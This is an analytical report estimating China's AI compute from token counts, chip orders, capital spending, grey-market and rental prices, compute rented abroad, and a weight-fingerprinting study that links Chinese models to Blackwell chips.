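**Cached input.** An AI agent works through a task in many short turns, and each request resends the whole session history. The server can store the results of processing earlier text, so it only has to process what is new. vLLM (2026), an open-source project that develops software for running models, describes a set of real coding sessions in which the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. More than 96% of the input came from this cache. A simple count for a typical request would be about 142,400 tokens, but the chips would newly process or write only about 6,100.

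Counting cached tokens can produce very large totals. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, which covers tests up to September 2026, one B300 handled 71,955 tokens a second on those coding sessions, or 259 million an hour. That is about 104 million an hour per H100e. If 96% of the input came from the cache, only about 4.5 million of those 104 million tokens were new. Cached tokens take far less work than fresh input, though the chip still has to read them when it generates each new token.

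The sessions also vary by model. For DeepSeek's V4 models, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* gives a median input of 88,000 tokens and an output of 413. Input still exceeds output by more than 200 to 1, compared with less than 4 to 1 in DeepSeek's service a year and a half earlier.

Batching lets a chip read the model's weights from memory once and use them to write the next token for many users, but larger batches slow the service for each user. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* found that an H200 handled 1,388 tokens a second when each user received 30 a second, but only 249 when each user received 100.

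Memory capacity limits batch size. At 50 tokens a second per user, the H200 produced 982 tokens a second, while SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 for the H100. Both chips count as one H100e, but the H100's smaller memory probably leaves little room for users' data after storing its share of this very large model.

Spreading the model over more chips helps with that. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s that used separate chips for prefill and decode. It generated 22,300 tokens a second for every eight chips, or about 2,800 per chip. According to Yicai, a Chinese system called Mooncake handled 75% more requests on the same hardware by separating the two stages. Software alone can therefore change the number of chips a country needs.

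But Chinese services have become faster for each user, which tends to reduce the total throughput of the same hardware. CAICT found that domestic models generated an average of 78 tokens a second in August 2026, about twice the 2025 average. DeepSeek's service generated only 20 to 22 in February 2025. Its rate of 17.8 million tokens an hour may therefore be too high for 2026, unless more caching has made up the difference.

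The number of chips needed depends on model size. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends could realistically handle 3.1 trillion to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's large V4 Pro model, or 11 trillion to 17 trillion with mostly the smaller V4 Flash. China's 140 trillion tokens a day would need 29 to 45 such fleets with V4 Pro and 8 to 13 with mostly V4 Flash. If the chips are Ascend 950s, that is roughly 300,000 H100e with V4 Pro and fewer than 100,000 with mostly V4 Flash.

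Corvino's figure of 0.8 million tokens an hour could be right for a very large model on older chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip Comparison* shows an H200 handling 344 to 370 tokens a second with V4 Pro, or about 1.3 million an hour. But 0.8 million can't be the average for a country that uses 140 trillion tokens a day.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which sets the rules for an industry benchmark, counts both input and output, including cached input. Public reports of the Chinese totals don't specify whether the totals include the same things. TechNode says only that the 500 trillion measures "aggregate model processing activity".

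CCID and CAICT disagree, but both could be right if they treat cached input differently. If 65% of the 500 trillion tokens came from caches, about 175 trillion would be left. The cached share was 44% of all tokens in DeepSeek's 2025 service and over 95% in the coding sessions, so 65% is a plausible national average, but this explanation is only a guess.

The next table shows how many H100e each official count would require at different rates. The benchmark rates assume chips are always busy, so a real service would need more chips than those rows show. DeepSeek's rate is a full-day average that already includes some idle time.

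| Tokens per H100e-hour | Basis | 140 trillion a day (March) | 175 trillion (June, CCID) | 500 trillion (June, CAICT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | Corvino's assumption | 7.3 million | 9.1 million | 26 million |
| 1.3 million | V4 Pro on an H200 | 4.5 million | 5.6 million | 16 million |
| 3.5 million | R1 on an H200, 50 tokens a second per user | 1.7 million | 2.1 million | 6.0 million |
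| 17.8 million | DeepSeek's own service, 2025 | 0.33 million | 0.41 million | 1.2 million |
| 104 million | V4 Pro on a B300, coding agents | 0.06 million | 0.07 million | 0.20 million |

DeepSeek's service is the best guide to an average because its rate comes from real traffic on hardware that China has. At that rate, the March count would need about 330,000 deployed H100e. Subtracting surveillance, military, industrial and recommendation systems from Corvino's 431,000 leaves a comparable figure of at most about 295,000.

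The two figures are surprisingly close given how different their inputs are. At 0.8 million tokens an hour, the chips behind that 295,000 would process about 3 trillion tokens a day. Cunningham puts DeepSeek's own demand in mid-2026 at 3 trillion to 10 trillion a day, excluding its free chatbot. So Corvino seems to have assumed far too few tokens and far too many chips per token, and the two errors nearly cancel.

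Replacing Corvino's language-model figure with the token counts gives another estimate of the minimum installed base. Surveillance, military, industrial and recommendation systems would need about 136,000 H100e at his 55% utilisation, and training would need another 128,000. Adding language models at DeepSeek's rate would bring the total to about 0.6 million H100e for March, and for June to 0.7 million with CCID's token count or 1.4 million with CAICT's. These totals leave out video generation and use a training figure that is probably too low, so if DeepSeek's rate is typical, they are more likely than Corvino's original 558,000 to understate the requirement. Smaller providers are probably less efficient than DeepSeek, which would raise the requirement further.

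### Workloads without a token count

Surveillance, military and industrial systems, along with recommendation algorithms, use 75,000 of the 237,000 H100e running inference, or 32%. These systems mostly don't process text, so the official token counts are of little use for checking the 75,000 figure.

Recommendation systems choose what to show people on apps such as Douyin, Taobao, Kuaishou and Pinduoduo. Their use falls little overnight, unlike that of chatbots. Corvino assigns them 30,000 H100e but notes that much of the work runs on specialised accelerators or small chips outside data centres. A count of Nvidia and Huawei chips would leave out that hardware, so including its workload in demand overstates how many of the counted chips China needs.

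Surveillance could need far more compute than he estimates. He puts the number of cameras in China at 600 million to 700 million. Chips in or near a camera can detect that a person is present, but recognising the same person across many cameras may need a data centre. Even if all 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems went to surveillance, there would be one H100e for every 14,000 cameras.

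The compute needed for surveillance depends on how many cameras send footage to data centres and how many streams a chip can process. If a tenth of 650 million cameras send footage, surveillance would need 65,000 H100e at 1,000 streams per H100e, or 325,000 at 200 streams. The share of cameras and the number of streams per chip are both invented, but nobody has published better figures for the whole country.

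There is almost no public evidence of military use, and Corvino says he trusts his figure for this whole group least. Removing the group's 75,000 H100e would lower his final total by about 680,000, and tripling them would raise it by 1.4 million. Dividing running compute by the 20% instead would make these changes about 375,000 and 750,000.

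## Reading unmet demand from orders, spending and prices

Workload counts miss part of the demand for compute, because companies can't use chips they don't have. If a lab wants to train a model on 20,000 chips but can get only 10,000, even a perfect workload count would include only 10,000. The scarcer chips become, the more workload counts measure supply instead of demand.

Unmet demand is the compute that Chinese companies would buy or rent at current prices but cannot get, so it changes with the price. In an invented example, a country has 60,000 chips for rent.

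| Rent per chip per hour | Chips companies want | Chips available | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| $3 | 80,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| $4 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |

Counting workloads would give 60,000 busy chips in every row. At $4, unmet demand is zero by definition, although the country has no more chips than before. If the same chips cost $2 abroad, the country's companies would want 40,000 more at that price. A shortage can therefore appear as unfilled orders, high prices or both. China has unfilled orders because Nvidia doesn't auction its licensed chips to the highest bidder, and high prices because grey-market brokers charge whatever buyers will pay.

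### Chip orders

Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. Fortune (2025) cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for around $12 billion, or $12,000 each. At that price, the new orders come to 1.3 million H20s (200,000 H100e), more than Nvidia shipped in all of 2024.

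Many of these orders were precautionary. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a Nikkei Asia story, reports that the three companies feared new American curbs and asked for about a million H20s, ideally by the end of May. That was roughly a year's supply, so treating it as five months of normal buying would overstate annual demand by a factor of 2.4. But demand had also risen, because DeepSeek's models were attracting new users, including smaller companies in healthcare and education.

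Nvidia delivered about $4.65 billion of H20s between February and April before sales stopped. That left roughly $11 billion of the orders unfilled, or 140,000 H100e. Unmet demand that spring was probably well below this, since buyers wanted some of the chips for later in the year.

The H200 orders were much larger. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of the chips for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Those orders equal about 2 million H100e, as much as all the compute China owned at the time. They would cost $54 billion at the $27,000 per chip reported in The Daily Star's *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*.

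Reports about individual buyers give smaller numbers. Rallies' *Nvidia demands full upfront payment for H200 chips* reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were each considering ordering more than 200,000 chips. If each had ordered 200,000, the two companies would account for only a fifth of the total, despite being among the largest buyers. Perhaps they eventually asked for far more, or several resellers placed orders for the same customer.

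Nvidia's payment terms should have discouraged duplicate orders. The company had sometimes accepted a deposit from Chinese customers, but it demanded full payment in advance for the H200. However, reports of these terms came after the 2 million figure, so it is unclear how many buyers had paid. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to demand full upfront payment for H200 GPUs from China customers* also reports that Chinese regulators had asked some companies to pause their orders.

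Nvidia had delivered at most about 110,000 H200s by late October 2026. The other 1.9 million ordered are a poor measure of unmet demand at that date, because many buyers will have turned to Ascends, smuggled chips or rented capacity instead. Reservations at foreign data centres have the same weakness as the H20 orders. In November, AsiaOne reported that Chinese companies were asking these centres to reserve Nvidia capacity because they feared new American restrictions.

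### Capital spending

Spending is harder to inflate than orders, but it covers more than chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. All three companies spent more cash than they brought in. Alibaba had earlier set aside $53 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, according to Moomoo's *China's Big Tech Firms Hoard Nvidia AI Chips*.

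ByteDance, which is private, may spend more than any of them. EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* reports a plan to spend 160 billion yuan, including 85 billion yuan (53%) on AI processors. *ByteDance (字节跳动) Raises 2026 AI Infrastructure Budget to 200 Billion RMB* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ByteDance had raised the overall plan to 200 billion yuan (about $29.4 billion) by May.

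That 53% may be too high for other companies. Everlyn and colleagues found that ByteDance rents nearly all of its data centre space in China, and a company that builds its own data centres has less money left for chips. Some of the chips also go to sites overseas, so they are not part of China's owned stock.

At Zhang's exchange rate, 85 billion yuan is about $12.5 billion. The table shows what ByteDance could buy if it spent the whole amount on one product, at prices from different months of 2025 and 2026.

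| Product | Price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, at the price of a planned ByteDance test order | $20,000 | 625,000 | 625,000 |
| H200, at the price reported for the 2 million orders | $27,000 | 463,000 | 463,000 |
| B300, in servers at the US price | $550,000 for eight | 182,000 | 455,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 250,000 yuan | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| B300, in servers at the October 2026 grey-market price | 17 million yuan for eight | 40,000 | 100,000 |

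The same budget buys six times as much compute in the top row as in the bottom row. A larger budget can therefore mean more expensive chips rather than more compute, so the increase in ByteDance's planned spending can't be converted into H100e without knowing what ByteDance bought.

Budgets also leave out chips that a company doesn't expect to get. EqualOcean's sources said ByteDance's spending could rise significantly if it could buy H200s freely. The American Bazaar, citing the South China Morning Post, put ByteDance's 2026 budget for Nvidia chips at 100 billion yuan if Washington allowed H200 sales. That is 15 billion yuan more than the 85 billion yuan budgeted for all AI processors, and the difference would buy about 82,000 H200s. The two budgets come from different newspapers and may not cover the same things, so the difference is only weak evidence of ByteDance's unmet demand.

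### Rental and grey-market prices

The price of a server with eight B300s has risen far faster in China than in the United States.

| Date | Price in China | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | 1.8 |
| October 2026 | over 17 million yuan | about 4.6 |
| November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 |

The first two prices come from a Reuters story in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The October price comes from *倒卖B300*, an investigation of the trade by the Chinese magazine 财经杂志. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the November price.

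These prices reflect supply and legal risk as well as demand, so they don't show that demand has quadrupled or quintupled. Smuggled supply tightened after American prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges in March, which would raise prices even if demand stayed the same. Sellers also charge more to cover their legal risk. But buyers should pay less for these machines because they have no warranty and Nvidia won't service them. Fear of American sanctions also makes many technology companies reluctant to own restricted chips.

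An asking price also doesn't prove a sale. 财经杂志 followed a broker who spent two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen without completing a deal. One owner would sell him a server only if he also signed up for eight more to be delivered later. In early December, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cited Shenzhen resellers who said B300 servers were out of stock and buyers were having to take older chips.

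Rental income gives another reason to doubt the highest prices. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports a rent of $7.72 per B300 per hour at the end of October, so a fully rented server would earn about $541,000 a year. That income would cover the server's American price in about a year, but it would take more than six years to cover a price of $3.4 million, even ignoring electricity costs. Unless Chinese rents are much higher, few buyers could justify that price by renting the server out.

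The price of an old A100 server is better evidence of scarcity. It rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Most of China's A100s arrived legally years ago, so smuggling risk explains little of the increase. Companies that pay three times the earlier price for servers with a chip launched in 2020 are probably short of newer chips.

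Rents are also less distorted than sale prices, because the server's owner bears most of the legal risk and handles repairs. 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026) puts the monthly rent of an H100 server around Beijing at 65,000 yuan in June and 96,000 in November. If the server has eight chips, the rent rose from about $1.65 to $2.45 per chip per hour. 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) gives $2.35 for one-year H100 leases in June, apparently on the world market, so renting in China was about 30% cheaper that month.

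The Financial Times found that Chinese rents had already matched or passed American ones, apparently earlier than 中财网's figures imply. Differences in contract length or location could explain the discrepancy. The newspaper attributed China's previously lower rents to plentiful smuggled chips.

Rents in China and on the wider market moved in opposite directions after Washington restricted remote access in November. 方 reports that B300 rents in China rose by almost 10% from the middle of the month. Stan reports that the rent on the wider market fell 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19, as Asian data centres with spare capacity meant for Chinese customers looked for American customers instead. Some of that fall may have come before the rule. But a worldwide rise in AI demand would have pushed both rents up, so the divergence is good evidence that Chinese companies wanted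 more compute than they could get at home.

### Shortages at particular companies

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors in July 2026, and a transcript leaked. Cunningham reports that Liang described an allotment of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. The word "allotment" suggests that someone was rationing the chips, and 16,000 is only about 1% of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

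Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascends could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, the later stages in which a lab refines a model, so the allotment doesn't prove that DeepSeek was short of compute for its users. Training a large new model from scratch would be harder. He estimates that a run the size of Kimi K3 would take 90 days on about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs. On 16,000 it would take about 150 days, with no chips left for users. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, which it still seems to reserve for its most important training runs. A lab without Nvidia chips might train a smaller model or release it later, and a workload count would not include the training it had given up.

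Other accounts also describe a shortage. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* concludes from visits to Moonshot and other leading companies that a lack of compute is holding back Chinese AI. In November, Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud said demand was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

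中财网 cites financial research with a similar ratio, in which Chinese supply grows by 128% and demand by 417%. If those are annual rates and supply starts equal to demand, it would cover 44% of demand after one year and 19% after two. Shortages that severe should have raised rents by much more than the 48% increase around Beijing between June and November. Cloud companies and the analysts who recommend their shares also have an interest in describing demand as enormous.

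Some companies found enough compute to grow very quickly. The Standard cites a Morgan Stanley note that token use at MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen rose as much as six- or sevenfold from December 2025 to February and March 2026. These companies must have had spare chips, rented more or used much less compute per token. Price rises are also ambiguous evidence of unmet demand. By June, cloud companies in China and abroad had raised AI compute prices by up to 34%, but 中财网 attributes this to higher supply costs.

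### How idle capacity and shortages coexist

Reports of half-empty Chinese data centres are consistent with unmet demand for AI compute, because vacancy rates usually measure unused space and power, not idle chips. Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. The two coexist partly because Chinese developers built many sites for small customers before AI companies wanted large ones. A hall may also be empty because its tenant can't get chips, in which case the shortage is causing the vacancy.

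China also has idle chips. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes unused low-end and mid-range capacity to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between owners and users. Government policy probably contributed. Tao notes that Beijing encouraged local governments to build somewhat ahead of demand, and later required subsidised data centres to use only Chinese chips. Cities could therefore end up with data centres full of chips that few customers knew how to use.

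Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, told an industry conference in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", according to Yicai Global. Chips may be in the wrong place or in groups of the wrong size. Capacity that is tight at busy hours can also sit idle at quiet ones because providers don't lower their prices then.

These mismatches hurt training most. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does about three times as much inference as an Ascend 950DT but eight to ten times as much large-scale training. Chips from different Chinese designers also use different software and interconnects, so ten idle groups of 5,000 chips can't simply be combined into one cluster of 50,000. The smaller groups can still run experiments and serve users, which frees better chips for training.

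A national total can hide the shortage, so unmet demand has to be added up separately for each type of compute:

unmet demand = the sum, over all types, of (compute wanted − compute available), counting any surplus as zero

Another invented example shows the difference.

| Type of compute | Available | Wanted | Idle | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters suited to training | 60,000 | 80,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
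| Small groups of hard-to-use chips | 40,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 105,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |

Subtracting total supply from total demand gives a shortage of 5,000 chips, a quarter of the real unmet demand. If customers wanted only 10,000 of the hard-to-use chips, the same subtraction would give a surplus of 10,000, even though the training labs would still be 20,000 short.

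## Counting compute rented abroad

A Chinese lab that can't get a large training cluster at home can try to rent one abroad. Until November 2026, US export controls restricted where a chip could go but generally not who could use it. Investor Stephen Wu told AFP, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that Nvidia chips could sit in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

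*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains why the law allowed this. BIS could have set conditions on remote use when it controlled chip exports to foreign data centres, but it had not done so. It had even less power over data centres in the United States, because selling a chip to a company operating there isn't an export. BIS now seems to take a stricter view of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS's November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status.

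### How Chinese companies rent chips

The simplest arrangement is to rent from a large American cloud company. There is little public evidence of how much compute Chinese companies rent inside the United States. Tan thinks they probably rent some there but prefer other countries, where the US government has less power to collect intelligence on them.

Chinese companies can also use neoclouds, smaller providers that specialise in renting out AI chips. In December 2025, for example, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s. ChinaTalk describes neoclouds as the least understood part of China's remote access to compute, and reports hearing many stories of Chinese customers repeatedly asking them for capacity.

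In the largest known projects, a provider installs chips in a data centre, often in South-East Asia, and a Chinese company commits to renting most or all of it for years. Tan reports that Chinese customers there have signed contracts of five to seven years. That may be most of a chip's useful life, so the customer gets nearly as much use from the chips as an owner would.

### The two direct estimates

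King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e of US compute. The upper figure is Epoch AI's estimate of world chip sales minus the chips that Chinese companies could not have rented.

| What King counts | H100e |
|---|---|
| Leading AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Left after removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
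| Left after removing chips that American frontier labs use at cloud providers | 11 million |
| Commercially available to rent | 9 million |

The last step presumably removes buyers in Epoch AI's "Other" category that don't rent out their chips. For the labs' share, King included data centres that opened as late as May 2026, because a chip sold in late 2025 can take three to six months to test and install.

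The 9 million H100e is the total that cloud companies could rent to all customers, so Chinese companies could use all of it only if nobody else used any. They also seem unable to afford that much. At the $32,000 per H100e implied by Tencent's contract, 9 million H100e would require $288 billion of commitments, more than 14 times the combined capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in the second quarter of 2026.

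King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if press reports are accurate. This lower bound comes from rentals that journalists have uncovered, and at Tencent's price it would cost a more believable $21 billion. But it is a minimum only if the chips were already running for Chinese customers. King describes Malaysian capacity as compute that China "is renting, or will be renting", which suggests that some of it was not yet being rented.

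She also says that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be increasing China's compute by more than 60%. If the addition is 670,000 H100e, that implies a starting stock of about 1.1 million, which is close to Epoch AI's ownership figure. That figure leaves out smuggled chips. The same addition would be only a third of the fuller count for the end of 2025, which is 2.03 million H100e.

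ChinaTalk built its estimate from individual projects. Its Monte Carlo simulation works roughly like this:

remote access = (reserved clusters + chips rented in other data centres) × multiplier for undiscovered access

Each project has its own range. ByteDance's cluster with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor is the largest source of uncertainty, followed by Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in South-East Asia. The range is narrower where the number of chips is known, as with the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. For data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, ChinaTalk based its ranges on tender documents and other reports. The median estimate is 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

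That range looks too narrow. ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties", yet its upper limit for remote access is only three times the lower, compared with seven times for smuggled chips. This is possibly because the simulation draws each project's size independently, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If journalists tended to report planned capacity as though it were already running, most of the projects' sizes would be overestimated and the errors wouldn't cancel.

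As with the detection rate for smuggling, nobody has measured the multiplier. If known projects supplied a hypothetical 700,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.2 would give a total of 840,000, while a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million. ChinaTalk's estimate and King's lower bound are also not independent, because both rely heavily on public reports about the same few companies.

### What the documented cases add up to

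The table converts the main cases to H100e, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5.

| Chinese user and provider | Chips | H100e | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance with Oracle, Johor | 250,000 B300-equivalents | 625,000 | Planned full size |
| ByteDance with Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwells | 90,000 | Being installed |
| Tencent with a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Contracted |
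| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 | Working |
| Moonshot, Thailand | Not disclosed | Unknown | In use, according to a US official |

The first figure comes from Erich Grunewald, who cited SemiAnalysis when he wrote that ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle would "perhaps" reach that size. He gave its location only as South-East Asia, but it is presumably the Johor cluster. The figure of 36,000 chips comes from a Wall Street Journal report on ByteDance's plans in Malaysia, which appears to describe its project with the cloud company Aolani. The Moonshot case rests on a statement by White House adviser Michael Kratsios in the summer of 2026 that the company had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

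The four cases with numbers total 758,000 H100e. The Oracle cluster accounts for 82% of that, and less than 1% of the total is clearly described as working. Some of the rest must have been running by late 2026, but an analyst who counts all of it as current supply is relying mostly on the planned size of one project.

Malaysia imported too few chips for the Johor cluster to have been close to full size at the end of 2025. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Even if all of them were Blackwells, they would total only 690,000 H100e. American cloud companies operating in Malaysia took some of those chips, and smugglers probably sent others to China.

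If ChinaTalk's simulation counted most of the Johor cluster's planned capacity, its figure of 1.03 million better describes late 2026 or 2027 than the end of 2025. The capacity running at the end of 2025 could easily have been below King's figure of 670,000.

A good deal of rented compute could also be unreported. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) describes an investigation which found that Aivres, a Californian company, had exported $3 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to South-East Asia since 2024. Aivres is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions. At the prices in the known smuggling cases, $3 billion would buy 170,000 to 200,000 H100e. The servers may have gone to customers from any country, so the exports are worth investigating but should not be added to the total. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access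 to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, the company in one of the two largest alleged smuggling cases, sold remote access to Chinese companies.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026, news outlets reported that researchers had found signs of restricted chips in six Chinese AI models. The study is Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit. It uses only the models' published weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output.

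Before training starts, software gives each weight a random-looking starting value. It generates these values from a number called the seed, and the same seed with the same settings always produces the same values. To save time, the chip splits the job among many threads that run in parallel. With 40 threads, the first fills positions 1, 41 and 81, and with 48, it fills positions 1, 49 and 97. Chips with different numbers of threads therefore put the same random values in different places.

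For a large model, the number of threads is 2,048 times the number of processor cores on the chip.

| Nvidia chips | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 and H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200 and GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of the weights, but a few stay almost exactly at their starting values, such as the weights for words that never appeared in the training data. Many others remain weakly correlated with their starting values. DePue's team searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best matched these traces, then tested it on weights they had left out of the search. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, they also reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips.

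DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched the B200 or B300. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash matched the GB200 or GB300. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips.

The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, but with so few tests, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. A match by chance is much less likely than that. The best accidental match in a search of this size should be about 8 standard deviations above random noise, while the strongest evidence for each of the six models is between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

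Mistakes are more likely in interpreting a match. AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same layouts if some of its cores are switched off. DePue's team ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by checking 377 values that Nvidia and AMD chips calculate slightly differently. The published weights agreed with Nvidia in 363 cases and with AMD in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, although a lab would have had to set up a whole AMD cluster in an unusual way to produce those results. A lab could also create the starting weights on one kind of chip and train on another, but there is no obvious reason to do so for six models.

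The study can't tell rented chips from smuggled ones. A GB300 in Thailand and a GB300 in Shenzhen would produce the same starting values from the same seed, and DePue says that the findings don't establish where the chips were. Other evidence has to settle that question for each company:

- Kratsios's statement about Thailand points towards renting for Kimi K3. Owen notes that he cited US intelligence sources, but he published no technical evidence.
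- The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched".

The type of chip is also weak evidence of whether a model used rented chips. Most reports of the Chinese grey market describe servers with eight chips. The GB300's 72-chip racks are harder to smuggle and to run without Nvidia's help, so the four models that match the GB200 or GB300 are somewhat more likely to have used rented chips. Someone could still have smuggled the racks in pieces.

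A Hopper match doesn't rule out renting either. The newest readable models from Alibaba and Tencent both match Hopper chips, even though Alibaba reportedly trains its models in South-East Asia and Tencent has a contract for 15,000 B200s. The companies may have rented Hoppers, or used their Blackwells for inference or for unreleased models. The method also can't distinguish a legally imported H800 from a smuggled H100 or a rented H200.

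DePue estimated the size of each training run from the arithmetic it needed:

chips = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (chip speed × 35% × length of run)

Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token, and 35% is the share of the chip's peak speed that training is assumed to achieve. The formula gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed using 2,048. For Kimi K3, it gives 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells over two to three months, or 120,000 to 270,000 chip-days. Cunningham's model gives 250,000 chip-days for a run that size.

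The five separate runs (K3.1-Pro may be a later version of K3) would need 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwells, or 17,000 to 23,000 H100e, if they all happened at once. That is about 2% of ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access and 3% of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, so either source could easily have supplied enough chips. The labs will have used more chips for experiments and failed runs.

These estimates also suggest that small rentals matter more than they seem. Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. But if DePue's figures are right, a cluster of that size could have trained Kimi K3 in about three months.

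### Limits on using rented chips

Latency, the delay in sending data over a distance, probably does not prevent Chinese companies from using chips they rent abroad for large-scale training. ChinaTalk says it probably does, though a reader disputes this in a comment under the article. The chips constantly exchange data during training, but all of that traffic stays inside the data centre. The engineers in China only have to send code and data and receive the finished weights.

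The distances are also modest. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, so a signal in optical fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds to make the round trip. A chatbot user would barely notice even twice that delay, because it mostly affects the wait for the first word. Sending 30 trillion tokens of training text, at about four bytes each, would take a little over a day over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in South-East Asia.

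Latency would be a serious problem if a company tried to combine chips in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia into one training run. ChinaTalk may have had this in mind, since its total adds up many separate sites. A million H100e spread across a dozen countries can't do the same work as one cluster of that size, but several of the known sites are each large enough to train a leading model.

The reader suggests that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. These rules should matter little for the first stage of training, which relies largely on public text. They matter more when a company refines a model on its users' conversations or serves users in China from a foreign data centre. Rented chips are therefore probably most useful for early training and for customers outside China. An estimate that treats them as equivalent to domestic chips will overstate how much inference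 they can support for users in China.

Contract risk became the most serious limit in November 2026. A Chinese company that has reserved a data centre for five to seven years can lose access if the US government changes the rules or the provider decides that serving it is no longer worthwhile.

### The November rush and the new rule

Chinese companies anticipated some of this. On 12 November AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to secure Nvidia capacity abroad, and that smaller AI labs were thinking of approaching large providers in South-East Asia.

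They were worried about the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed 369 to 22 in January. The Senate had not acted on the bill when BIS released its own rule three days after the Reuters report.

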